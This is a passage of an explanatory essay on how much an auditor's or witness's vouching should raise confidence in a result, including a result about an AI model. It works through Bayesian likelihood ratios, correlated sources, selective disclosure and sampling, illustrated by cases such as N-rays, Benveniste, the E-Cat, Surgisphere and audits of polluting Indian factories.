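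Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with special knowledge can say whether it is true, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Even a novice can therefore recognise the expertise of someone who is repeatedly right about such things. An auditor can build such a record if companies later release the models she has vouched for and outsiders rerun the tests.

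Such a record would have gaps. The released model may not be the version the auditor vouched for. If she agreed that a model could not do something dangerous, a year without the model doing it would not prove her right, though a single later success would prove her wrong. And if a company shelves a model because of her warning, outsiders may never learn whether the warning was justified. Her record on open models is some guide if she works the same way on restricted ones. Somebody could also test her directly by planting errors in a set of records and counting how many she finds. That would measure how well she finds errors, but not whether she would report them to a paying client.

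## How much should a voucher's word change belief?

Suppose someone tests an auditor by planting errors. She reviews 100 results that the tester knows are true and 100 that he knows are false, and she confirms 95 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. She then confirms a real result that readers can't check. Readers can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how much her word should raise their confidence in that result.

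The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, a chapter on evidence in court, put the rule into words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing from the voucher, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the voucher confirms a true result, divided by how often she confirms a false one. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests, where it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003).

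This auditor's likelihood ratio is 95/20, or 4.75. A reader who starts at 50% has prior odds of 1 and ends with odds of 4.75, which is a probability of 4.75/5.75, or 83%. A reader who starts at 10% ends at 35%, and has used her word just as correctly. Mortera and Dawid note that courts often instruct forensic experts to state only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the people judging the case.

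The rate of false confirmations matters most. If the auditor confirmed 99% of true results instead of 95%, the first reader would still be 83% confident in the result. If she confirmed 10% of false results instead of 20%, the reader's confidence would rise to about 90%. A voucher who confirms everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her word should not change a reader's belief.

A second voucher with the same rates multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, for a combined factor of 22.6, which takes the first reader to 96%. This holds only if the two vouchers are independent, meaning that once we know whether the result is true, one's verdict doesn't make the same verdict from the other more likely. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on combining imperfect sources, builds the same condition into its model.

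### Records that are wrong for everyone

Vouchers who read the same logs don't meet that condition. Suppose that, if the result is false, there is a 15% chance that the records shown to every voucher are wrong in the same way, perhaps because they leave out a run. Those records look like the records of a true result, so each voucher confirms the result 95% of the time. If the records are right, each voucher confirms the false result only 6.8% of the time. Each voucher's overall rate of false confirmation is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.068, which is still 20%, so one voucher still raises the reader's belief in the result to 83%.

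If the result is true, the probability that two vouchers both confirm it is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If it is false, the probability is 0.15 × 0.95² + 0.85 × 0.068², or about 14%. The ratio is 6.5, which takes the reader to about 87% instead of 96%. The second confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.36, because the first makes a second more likely even if the result is false. This is why Mortera and Dawid require the probabilities for evidence introduced partway through a case to be conditional on the evidence already given. A third confirmation multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

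For any number of vouchers *n*, the likelihood ratio when all of them confirm is

0.95ⁿ / (0.15 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.85 × 0.068ⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by 0.95ⁿ gives

1 / (0.15 + 0.85 × (0.068/0.95)ⁿ)

The fraction 0.068/0.95 is about 0.07, so its powers quickly shrink toward zero as *n* grows, leaving 1/0.15, or 6.67. However many vouchers sign, they can't multiply a reader's odds by more than that. A reader who started at 50% can therefore reach at most 87%, and one who started at 10% can reach at most 43%.

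Better records can raise this ceiling, but better vouchers can't as long as they depend on the same records. If the chance of a shared fault fell to 5%, the ceiling would rise to 20, which would limit the first reader's belief to 95%. Two auditors with the same error rates and no fault in common, one reading the logs and the other watching a fresh run, would bring that reader back to 96%, which a thousand auditors reading the logs could not do.

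Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in computing. Cryptographic software often has to test whether a very large number is prime. Each round of a standard test catches a non-prime at least three-quarters of the time, so the chance that one slips through 64 rounds should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But all the rounds run on the same machine. Using Google's data on memory errors, Gunn and colleagues estimated that the chance of an error flipping one particular bit within a month is about 2.6 in 10 trillion. They assumed that this flip would make the program pass every number. After about 21 rounds, the flip is more likely than a mistake by the test itself, so further rounds add almost no reliability, and error-correcting memory adds much more.

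Sources can also be partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine reports, models several reports as copies of a common source, each garbled to some degree. Suppose three reports agree, each is right 65% of the time, and the reader starts at 50%. The reader should end at 86% if the reports are independent, at 65% (the same as after one report) if they are word-for-word copies, and at about 74% if the correlation between one report's being right and another's is 0.3. A reader who ignores every report after the first because they share a source therefore loses some information.

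### The reports nobody sees

A producer may also choose which reports to publish. Suppose it asks three independent vouchers, each with the original rates of 95% and 20%, and publishes one favourable report. A reader who knows only about that report will be 83% confident in the result. But the producer will have a favourable report to publish unless all three vouchers refuse. If the result is true, that almost never happens. If it is false, all three refuse 51% of the time (0.8³), so the producer gets at least one favourable report 49% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1/0.49, or 2.05, and the reader should be 67% confident. If the producer had asked ten vouchers, one favourable report would justify only 53% confidence.

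These figures assume that the producer publishes only one favourable report, no matter how many it has. If the reader knows that the producer would have published every favourable report, a single report means that the other two vouchers refused. One endorsement and two refusals are far more likely if the result is false, so the reader's belief in the result should then be about 2% rather than 67%.

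The meaning of silence also depends on that choice. Suppose the reader knows that the producer hired one voucher and would certainly have published a favourable report. If no report appears, the voucher must have refused, which happens with 5% of true results and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1/16, and the reader's belief in the result falls from 50% to 6%. But a favourable report may stay private because it describes something hazardous, or because a lawyer is still reading it. If half of all favourable reports stay private, silence follows 52.5% of true results and 90% of false ones, and the reader's belief falls only to 37%. Readers can't infer anything from silence if they don't know that the producer hired a voucher, which is a good reason to make producers name their vouchers before the work starts.

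Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* models a producer and a decision maker who would agree if they knew the truth, except that the decision maker demands stronger evidence before approving. It compares tests that the decision maker can observe with hidden tests whose results the producer may withhold. The producer gains from hidden testing only if the decision maker is already sufficiently inclined to approve. In some cases hidden testing benefits both, because a producer who can withhold bad results has less reason to stop testing, and may find results that persuade even the producer to withdraw.

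### Thirteen witnesses who agree

When witnesses may share a fault, further agreement among them can also lower a reader's confidence. Gunn and colleagues show this with a police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. In the experiments they draw on, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was there, and picked somebody 80% of the time when he was not. An innocent suspect in a line of six would therefore be picked about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues then add a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the police steer the witnesses. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

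The table shows how confident a reader who starts at 50% should be when every voucher or witness agrees.

| Number who agree | Independent vouchers | Vouchers sharing records | Witnesses at the parade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| 2 | 96% | 87% | 91% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 94% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 87% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 87% | 59% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 87% | 52% |

In a police identity parade, confidence in a unanimous identification peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. With thirteen unanimous witnesses, it is roughly what it was before any of them picked the man out. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

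The parade figures fall, while the shared-records figures only level off, because honest observers disagree more often at a parade. Vouchers confirm a result 95% of the time whether it is true or it is false and the records are bad, so a tenth confirmation doesn't help tell the two apart. But only about half the witnesses at a fair parade recognise a guilty man, so ten identifications in a row would be very unlikely. They are quite likely if the parade is biased, and a biased parade gives no evidence of guilt. So there is little cause for suspicion when ten auditors all approve a straightforward count. When ten specialists all approve a method that usually divides specialists, a reader has reason to ask whether the producer chose them for their views or edited their reports.

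Gunn and colleagues cite a rule of ancient Jewish law that fits this reasoning, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to condemn him to death. They modelled the court with error rates from research on juries, and assumed that at a biased trial each judge would vote to condemn 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, their figures imply that 20 votes to condemn make guilt about 99% likely, but all 23 make it only about 59% likely. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court must postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The judges also talked to each other, so their votes were not independent, and Gunn and colleagues do not claim that their results are exact.

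The general result also depends on the fault making the identifications worthless as evidence. If a biased identity parade still made witnesses slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, confidence would fall at first but rise again as hundreds of witnesses agreed.

### One source or two?

The auditor in the opening example had known error rates, but a reader often has to judge a voucher and the result at the same time. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this with a source that is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and says yes with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The auditor's rates fit this model if the reader thinks there is a 75% chance that she is reliable, and that otherwise she says yes 80% of the time. She then confirms 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 95%, of true results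 and 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, of false ones.

If the same auditor checks the result a second time and says yes again, the reader's confidence rises from 83% to 85%. A yes from a second, independent auditor would have raised it to 96%. The same auditor's second yes raises confidence only because an unreliable auditor might have changed their answer, so it would have no effect if unreliable auditors always said yes.

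Bovens and Hartmann show that two reports from one source sometimes support a hypothesis more strongly than one report from each of two independent sources. In their example, the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the event it predicts happens 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source says yes 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same source raise the hypothesis to 80%, while one from each of two sources raises it to 77%. An unreliable source would probably have said no at least once, so two positive reports from the same source raise the chance that it is reliable from 20% to 76%.

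This happens only when the chance that a source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source gives a negative report, exceeds one half. That might describe a cheap sensor that rarely goes off, but it is a poor description of a voucher whose clients want approval, since an unreliable one would probably say yes too often. For such vouchers, a second independent opinion is worth more.

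Bovens and Hartmann also find cases where a second positive report from the same source lowers confidence. Suppose a laboratory claims that a model can plan a complex attack, and one tester reports that the model solved two separate tasks. A model with that ability would solve each task 30% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time. The tester has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tester says yes 90% of the time, whatever the result. The first yes raises a reader's confidence in the laboratory's claim from 50% to 56%, but the second lowers it to 53%, because two reported successes on such hard tasks probably mean that the tester is unreliable.

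Vouching for an improbable result also makes the voucher less credible. If the auditor confirms a result that the reader gave a 1% chance, its probability rises to about 5%, but the chance that she is reliable falls from 75% to under 4%. McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that agreement between independent witnesses can restore the credibility that each has lost. If two more independent vouchers confirm the result, its probability rises to 52%, and the chance that the first auditor is reliable recovers to 41%. More witnesses of ordinary quality, if they are independent, can therefore make a strange event believable, as can the better witnesses Hume asked for.

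McGrew makes an exception for results that are improbable only because they are specific. A witness who reports the winning number in a fair lottery loses no credibility, although that number was very unlikely to win. Independent agreement on something so specific can be especially persuasive. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses this effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two witnesses each have an even chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise pick a suspect at random. If they name the same man out of 10 equally likely suspects, the probability that he is guilty is 93%. With 100 suspects it rises to 99%, because two random guesses are less likely to match.

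### Where the rates come from

All these answers depend on rates that a reader of a real report usually doesn't have. Planting errors can show how often an auditor misses errors of the kinds planted. The 15% chance that everyone's records are wrong is much harder to estimate. Measuring it directly would require a collection of false results and a count of how many had records that misled everyone, and that count would omit the faults nobody discovered. Gunn and colleagues faced the same problem with identity parades. They lacked data for a range of biases, so they modelled parades as either fair or heavily biased. They also tried rates of biased parades below 1%, such as one in 10,000, but suspected that these were too optimistic.

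A reader can't work out the rates from the reports alone either. A voucher who always confirms what the reader already believes will seem reliable, whether she is well informed or merely agreeable. To measure the rates, someone has to find out later which of the results she vouched for were true.

Bovens and Hartmann's basic model also assumes that a source's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. This is reasonable for a thermometer, but it fails if producers with bad results look for lenient vouchers, because false results will then tend to have less reliable vouchers than true ones.

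A reader can still use the calculation in reverse, starting from how sure they want to be. Going from 50% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 19. If every voucher used the same records, the reader must believe there is less than a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5%, that those records would mislead everyone if the result were false. A reader who starts at 10% and also wants to reach 95% must believe that the chance is less than 1 in 171.

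## What can an outsider check without repeating the experiment?

When several people vouch for a result, their agreement adds less the more likely it is that the same faulty records would mislead them all. An outsider can make that less likely by comparing the producer's records with something else, such as a rerun of the calculations, a hospital's own files, or how an apparatus behaves when someone secretly changes it.

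### Running the calculations again

Many results in economics come from a computer program that turns a data file into a table, and anyone who has both can run the program again. *CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026) describes a service whose checkers run an author's code on the author's data and compare the output with the paper. If the two differ, the checkers contact the author, who repairs the code or data, and then they try again. When the results match, they write a report and help the author publish it with the paper, code and data. The report shows that the program now produces the published numbers, though it may not have done so at first.

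The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* gives a similar job to a data editor. Authors who can't make their data public must say so when they submit a paper, and the editor may check their reasons. By the association's count, the data editor's laboratory has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts since it started in 2019. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all the checks. That training is enough because they only have to find out whether the code gives the published results, not whether the economics is sound.

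Results can be recomputed even when the data are confidential. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* covers articles based on confidential data held at CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to such files. A separate non-profit agency, cascad, obtains a copy of the same raw data and tests whether the researcher's code reproduces the tables and figures. It works in a different secure environment from the researcher's, so the code can't depend on a file that only the researcher has. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot. Readers without permission to see the data can rely on cascad's check, but they may not learn what the check involved. TRACE, a project to certify computations where they are first run, is meant to solve this problem.

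Recomputing a published result can reveal both errors and debatable choices. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since the Second World War. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the figure and asked them for their spreadsheet, where he found that a formula had left out five countries. In 2013 he and his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated average growth of 2.2%. The formula explained only a small part of the difference, and most of it came from which years Reinhart and Rogoff had included and how they had weighted the countries. They admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting, and recomputing the average couldn't settle that disagreement.

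Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) tried recomputation on a large scale in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*. Teams re-ran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals, then varied them, for instance by changing the sample or the definition of the outcome. An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), reported that over 85% of the results were fully reproducible from the authors' own files, but that about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors. A result can be reproducible despite a coding error because a faulty program gives the same wrong answer every time. The results held up in about 70% of the 5,511 variations.

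These articles were not a random sample. The organisers assigned an article to only 13.6% of the teams, and the others chose their own, sometimes perhaps because they already doubted the findings. A team that wants to find a failure can also look for a variation that produces one. The figures may therefore make the literature look worse than it is. Like any recount, re-running the code also can't show whether the data were true.

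### Back to the patients' files

In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy facts from patients' medical files onto the trial's forms, which statisticians then analyse. A monitor can visit the hospital and compare the forms with the files line by line. This practice, called source data verification, can catch copying errors, side effects left off the forms, and patients who don't exist.

Catrin Tudur Smith and colleagues measured what such checks achieved in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (2012). Monitors had checked all the records of a trial of two treatments for pancreatic cancer, so the researchers could analyse the data from before and after the checks. The monitors had found discrepancies in most of the variables examined, but correcting them made almost no difference to the result for survival, the main outcome. The ratio between the death rates in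 the two groups was 1.18 either way. The researchers got the same ratio with a much cheaper method, which was to skip the monitors' visits and take dates of death from an outside source.

The checks changed the result more for tumour shrinkage, which doctors judge from scans. The better treatment seemed to multiply the odds of shrinkage by 2.45 before the checks and by only 1.67 afterwards. One trial can't show how often this happens, but the pattern makes sense. Deaths are harder to record wrongly than tumour measurements, and random copying errors tend to cancel out between the groups.

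Comparing two records can expose fraud if the culprit changed only one of them. In 1990, staff of a large American breast-cancer research group noticed that two reports of the same operation from a Montreal hospital were identical except for the date. The surgeon, Roger Poisson, had been altering records so that patients who didn't qualify could enter trials. US investigators later counted 115 falsifications. If he had put the false date in every copy, a monitor comparing them would have found nothing wrong.

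In most large drug trials, the patients and doctors don't know who is getting the drug, and the company isn't supposed to know how the groups compare until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the unblinded results while the trial is still running and can recommend stopping it if patients are coming to harm.

A trial's monitoring committee can also notice when a company misreports the results. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a trial of about 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The committee had seen later results, and it warned the company and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases that the announcement used outdated data. The institute made the warning public within a day, and later that week AstraZeneca published a new figure of 76%. The correction was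 small, but nobody could have made it from the announcement alone. The committee could not have noticed if a clinic had recorded infections wrongly, because such committees work from tables drawn from the trial's database and don't visit clinics.

### Sixty records out of a thousand

Checking every record is expensive, so monitors often check a sample. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patient records, of which 50 are wrong, and a monitor picks 60 at random. Each pick has about a 95% chance of being a correct record, so the chance that all 60 are correct is about

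0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

The monitor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. The exact figure is 95.8%, because each correct record she sets aside slightly raises the share of wrong ones among those left. The total number of records hardly matters. If 5% of a million records were wrong, checking 60 would still give her about the same chance.

Rarer errors are harder to catch by sampling. If only 10 of the 1,000 records are wrong, a sample of 60 finds at least one of them 46% of the time, and the monitor would need to check about 260 to get back to a 95% chance. A sample of 60 would miss a single forged record 94% of the time. So if all 60 records are correct, she can be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the 1,000 are wrong, but she can't conclude that none are. If she finds three wrong records, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

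All these figures assume that she draws from the complete pile. Suppose the producer gives her 950 records and keeps back the 50 wrong ones. Her chance of finding an error falls to zero, even if she reads all 950. If the producer keeps back only 40 of the wrong ones, she has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. In either case she could truthfully report that she had drawn 60 records at random and checked them all. This can happen without any dishonesty, for example if somebody stored the failed runs in another folder.

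Financial auditors deal with the problem by checking in two directions. They start from an entry in the company's books and look for the invoice behind it, which can expose an invented sale. Auditors call this "vouching", in a narrow sense of the word. They also start from a delivery note and look for the entry in the books, which can expose a missing entry. This is called "tracing". The monitor could use tracing by drawing 60 names at random from the hospital pharmacy's list of people who received the trial drug and looking for each of them in the trial's records. If 5% of the people on the list were missing from the records, she would find at least one missing name about 95% of the time. This works only if the producer had no part in making the pharmacy's list.

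### The missing prism

Complete and honest records can still be wrong if the people who made them saw what they expected to see. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new radiation, which he named N-rays after his university at Nancy. He detected them by eye in a dark room, where they were supposed to make a small spark or a strip of phosphorescent paint slightly brighter. In *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, Hines counts at least 30 papers that confirmed the rays in less than a year, though many skilled physicists outside France saw nothing. According to Penny's *The Blondlot Bombshell* (1991), some of these physicists met at a conference in 1904 and chose Robert Wood, an optics expert from Johns Hopkins University, to visit Nancy.

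Wood stayed about three hours and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* that September, without naming the laboratory. At first he only watched. His hosts told him that the spark grew brighter when the rays fell on it. When he couldn't see any change, they said his eyes were not sensitive enough, which a witness has no good way to rebut.

So Wood offered to block the rays with his hand and asked his hosts to call out each time he did it. Their calls did not match his movements. In the dark he set an aluminium prism, which was supposed to bend the rays, to the left or to the right, and asked which way it pointed. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. When he removed the prism, they still found the bright lines of the N-ray spectrum in the same places. Finally, he replaced a steel file, supposedly a source of the rays, with a piece of wood of the same size and shape. The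 observer could still see a dim clock face better with the piece in front of his eyes, even though wood was one of the few materials thought not to emit N-rays.

The second test proves little by itself, because someone who is guessing will get all three left-or-right questions wrong one time in eight. Removing the prism was a much stronger test, because without it there should have been no spectrum to find.

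Wood also questioned Blondlot's photographs, which did show the spark brighter with the rays than without. The operator built up the two images in alternating five-second exposures, moving the plate by hand, and he knew which image was supposed to come out brighter. Wood suspected that he was unconsciously giving it a fraction of a second more each time. The spark itself varied by about 25%, which added another source of error. Someone could have watched every exposure and honestly signed the record without noticing anything wrong. Wood suggested a blind test with two identical-looking sealed screens, one of which would block the rays. One person would change the screens and keep a record, and another would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place.

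Blondlot improved his equipment and still saw the rays. He and his supporters argued that critics like Wood had shown only that some observers were more sensitive than others. In 1905 a French journal proposed a decisive experiment, but the following year Blondlot refused to take part in such a "simplistic" test. By then French physicists had tried tests like Wood's without success. Readers had only Wood's word that he had removed the prism, but they didn't have to keep relying on it, because his letter described a test that others could carry out.

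### Tinfoil on the ceiling

In June 1988 *Nature* published a paper by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and colleagues in four countries. The paper reported that an antibody still affected human white blood cells when diluted so far that none of its molecules could remain. The journal printed a warning beside the paper and sent three people to watch the experiment in Benveniste's laboratory near Paris. The newsletter Science Frontiers (1988) listed them as John Maddox, a physicist and the journal's editor, James Randi, a professional magician, and Walter Stewart, an organic chemist. Stewart was also known for investigating scientific fraud. According to Omni (1989), the three read the laboratory's records for the previous five years and saw the experiment repeated seven times.

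The result depended on someone counting stained cells through a microscope, because cells that react to the antibody lose their stain. The early runs supported Benveniste, with all of the first four positive according to Science Frontiers and three according to other accounts. The visitors then set up three double-blind runs, giving every tube a random code twice so that the person counting could not know what was in it. Randi wrapped the key to the codes in tinfoil and taped it to the ceiling. Before opening it, the visitors asked whether anyone had complaints about the procedure, and nobody did. Once the key was opened, all three runs turned out to be negative.

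In the earlier runs that were not double-blind, repeated counts of the same sample also agreed more closely than chance should allow. If a sample should contain about 80 stained cells, chance alone will typically make repeated counts miss that figure by about 9 (the square root of 80). The visitors inferred that the counters were unintentionally adjusting what they saw.

Benveniste protested that none of the three knew any immunology, that they had "terrorized" his staff, and that they had not followed his normal protocol. Nobody needs immunology to shuffle and code test tubes, and a magician probably knows more than most immunologists about how people learn things they aren't supposed to know. But it takes an immunologist to judge whether the cells were in good condition that week, and frightened technicians may do poor work. Blinding stops people from seeing an effect that isn't there,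 but bad cells or poor work could still make them miss a real one.

Benveniste also argued in *Benveniste Replies* that nobody would have questioned the same data if the antibody had been at a normal concentration. He was probably right, but the extra scrutiny isn't unfair if, as Hume held, a strange report needs better witnesses than an ordinary one.

A later test dealt with most of these complaints. By then Benveniste claimed he could use a computer to record a molecule's effect and play it back into water. A team funded by the US Department of Defense used one of his machines, hired members of his laboratory as consultants and tried to keep relations friendly. It reported in 2006 that it had found no replicable effect. It got some positive results, but only when one particular member of Benveniste's group was running the equipment.

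*Benveniste’s Experiments Explained by a Non-Conventional Experimenter Effect* (Beauvais, 2018) is sympathetic to Benveniste but describes a similar pattern over many years. The laboratory got the results it expected when it blinded its own experiments, but the results were no better than chance when outsiders held the codes. Beauvais rules out ordinary errors and proposes a "quantum-like" connection between experimenters and cells, but it seems far more likely that the laboratory's own blinding didn't work.

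The visit had drawbacks, even if its conclusion was right. In a first-person account published by The Anomalist, a writer on Benveniste's side complains that 24 of the 200 experiments before the visit had explored something new, but only six of a comparable number did so afterwards. The rest of the later experiments repeated old work in the hope of convincing other scientists.

### The inventor's fuel

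In early 2014 six researchers, most of them from universities in Italy and Sweden, spent 32 days testing a device called the E-Cat in a laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland. Its inventor, Andrea Rossi, said it produced heat from a nuclear reaction involving nickel and hydrogen, at temperatures where physicists think this is impossible. The device was a sealed ceramic tube about 20 centimetres long with about a gram of powder inside. The researchers used meters to measure the electricity going in and thermal cameras to estimate the heat coming out. In *Observation of Abundant Heat Production from a Reactor Device* (2014), Giuseppe Levi and colleagues reported that the tube had given out 3.2 to 3.6 times as much energy as it took in.

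Critics concentrated on the thermal cameras. A thermal camera measures infrared light and calculates the temperature from it, using a setting for how readily the surface emits infrared at the wavelengths the camera detects. If the setting is too low, the camera overestimates the temperature. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a temperature that is 20% too high roughly doubles the calculated heat. The engineer Thomas Clarke argued that the researchers had used a figure for the ceramic averaged over all wavelengths, although the camera detects only some of them. With what he considered the right figure, the output was about the same as the input. The researchers could have settled this by running an empty tube at full temperature, but they ran one only at about 450°C, while the test reached about 1,400°C.

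The researchers' best reply was that a badly set camera could not have changed the atoms in the powder. Laboratory analysis showed that nickel-62, a rare form of nickel, had risen from about 4% of the powder's nickel to about 99%. But the same report says that Rossi helped put the powder into the tube and take it out. Nobody has shown that he switched the powder, but laboratories can buy nickel-62, and the test could not rule out a switch. Its most striking evidence therefore depended on the person whose claim the researchers were supposed to be checking. They could have avoided this by loading and emptying the tube themselves and keeping a sealed sample of the original powder.

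Industrial Heat, an American company that had bought a licence to the E-Cat, said in 2016 that it had tried for more than three years to substantiate Rossi's results, without success. Rossi sued the company, and they settled in 2017.

### Ninety-six thousand patients

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to people with Covid-19. The study used the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, which Surgisphere, a small American company, said it had collected. Among patients who took the drug, 18% died in hospital, compared with 9% of those who took neither it nor a related drug. Three days later the World Health Organization announced it had paused its own trial of the drug.

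Outsiders found problems without seeing the data. The study reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, but the whole country had officially recorded only 67. Surgisphere said it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. Other researchers asked which hospitals had taken part, and the company refused to name them.

One of the paper's four authors, Sapan Desai, ran Surgisphere. The other three, who hadn't seen the raw data, now arranged for independent reviewers to examine the full dataset, the contracts with the hospitals and an earlier audit report. Surgisphere refused to hand these over, citing its client agreements, and the reviewers withdrew. On 4 June the three authors retracted the paper, writing that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". On the same day the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's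 data.

Desai defended the database, and a company may well have signed contracts that forbid it to share hospital records. But cascad's reviewers also work with confidential data, so secrecy alone doesn't make an audit impossible. In the French system, CASD holds the data instead of the researcher and can give a second person access. Surgisphere held the only copy, had a stake in the result and could decide who saw the evidence.

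The retraction left open whether hydroxychloroquine was safe or useful. A large British trial called RECOVERY later found that 27% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those given ordinary care, a difference that chance could explain. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, but also nothing like the doubled death rate in Surgisphere's figures.

### What the voucher has to control

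In the Lugano and Surgisphere cases, the producer of the result controlled the item outsiders most needed to examine. Someone vouching for a result can accept a good deal of secrecy if somebody other than the producer holds that item, whether it is a gram of powder, a list of patients or the key to a code.

The visitors to Nancy and to Benveniste's laboratory could see everything, but the results depended on human judgement. In such cases, the people making the measurement must not know the expected answer, and someone outside their group has to keep it from them. The trial monitors' figures for tumour shrinkage suggest that this also applies to mainstream medicine.

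People who vouch for a result also need to know how that kind of result tends to go wrong. The researchers at Lugano knew plenty of physics but apparently misjudged how to measure the temperature of hot ceramic with a thermal camera. It might have been better to send a specialist in thermal cameras, and a magician to look for trickery.

It also helps if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Blondlot's colleagues mentioned fatigue only after they had got the prism wrong. In Benveniste's case, the investigators asked for complaints before opening the tinfoil. He still didn't accept the result, but their asking first gives everyone else a reason to take his later objections less seriously.

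Finally, people who vouch for a result must be free to say that they could not check it. The reviewers of Surgisphere's data never found out whether the data were real. But the authors could tell readers that the review had failed and why, which was enough to get both papers retracted in less than two weeks. If the reviewers had signed an agreement to keep quiet, the papers might have gone on influencing doctors for months.

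## Can a voucher chosen and paid by the producer be believed?

The three authors who had Surgisphere's data reviewed wanted to know whether the data were real. Producers usually have less reason to welcome bad news, yet in most kinds of auditing they choose the auditor, pay her and decide whether to rehire her. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much these terms matter by changing them for some Indian factories and not others.

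### Just below the limit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and the boiler gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the price, though the formal safeguards were otherwise strong. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose the right to practise.

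Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but carrying one out at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At such prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233, chosen at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat readings, called back-checks. The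 most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, engineers back-checked some of those too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in the boiler gases, auditors reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming to pass narrowly, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits reported, which suggests that the auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

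Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Of the new auditors' particle readings, 39% fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an auditor's confirmation. Under the old rules, back-checks found about 44 of every 100 readings over the limit, and auditors had passed about 29 of those 44. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they confirmed all the true claims of compliance and 65% of the false ones, a ratio of only 1.5. A reader who thought a claim 50% likely to be true should have raised that to 61% after an auditor confirmed it. Under the new rules, auditors confirmed about 14% of false claims, so the ratio is 7 and the same reader should end at 88%. Both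 ratios are too high if auditors sometimes failed clean readings by mistake.

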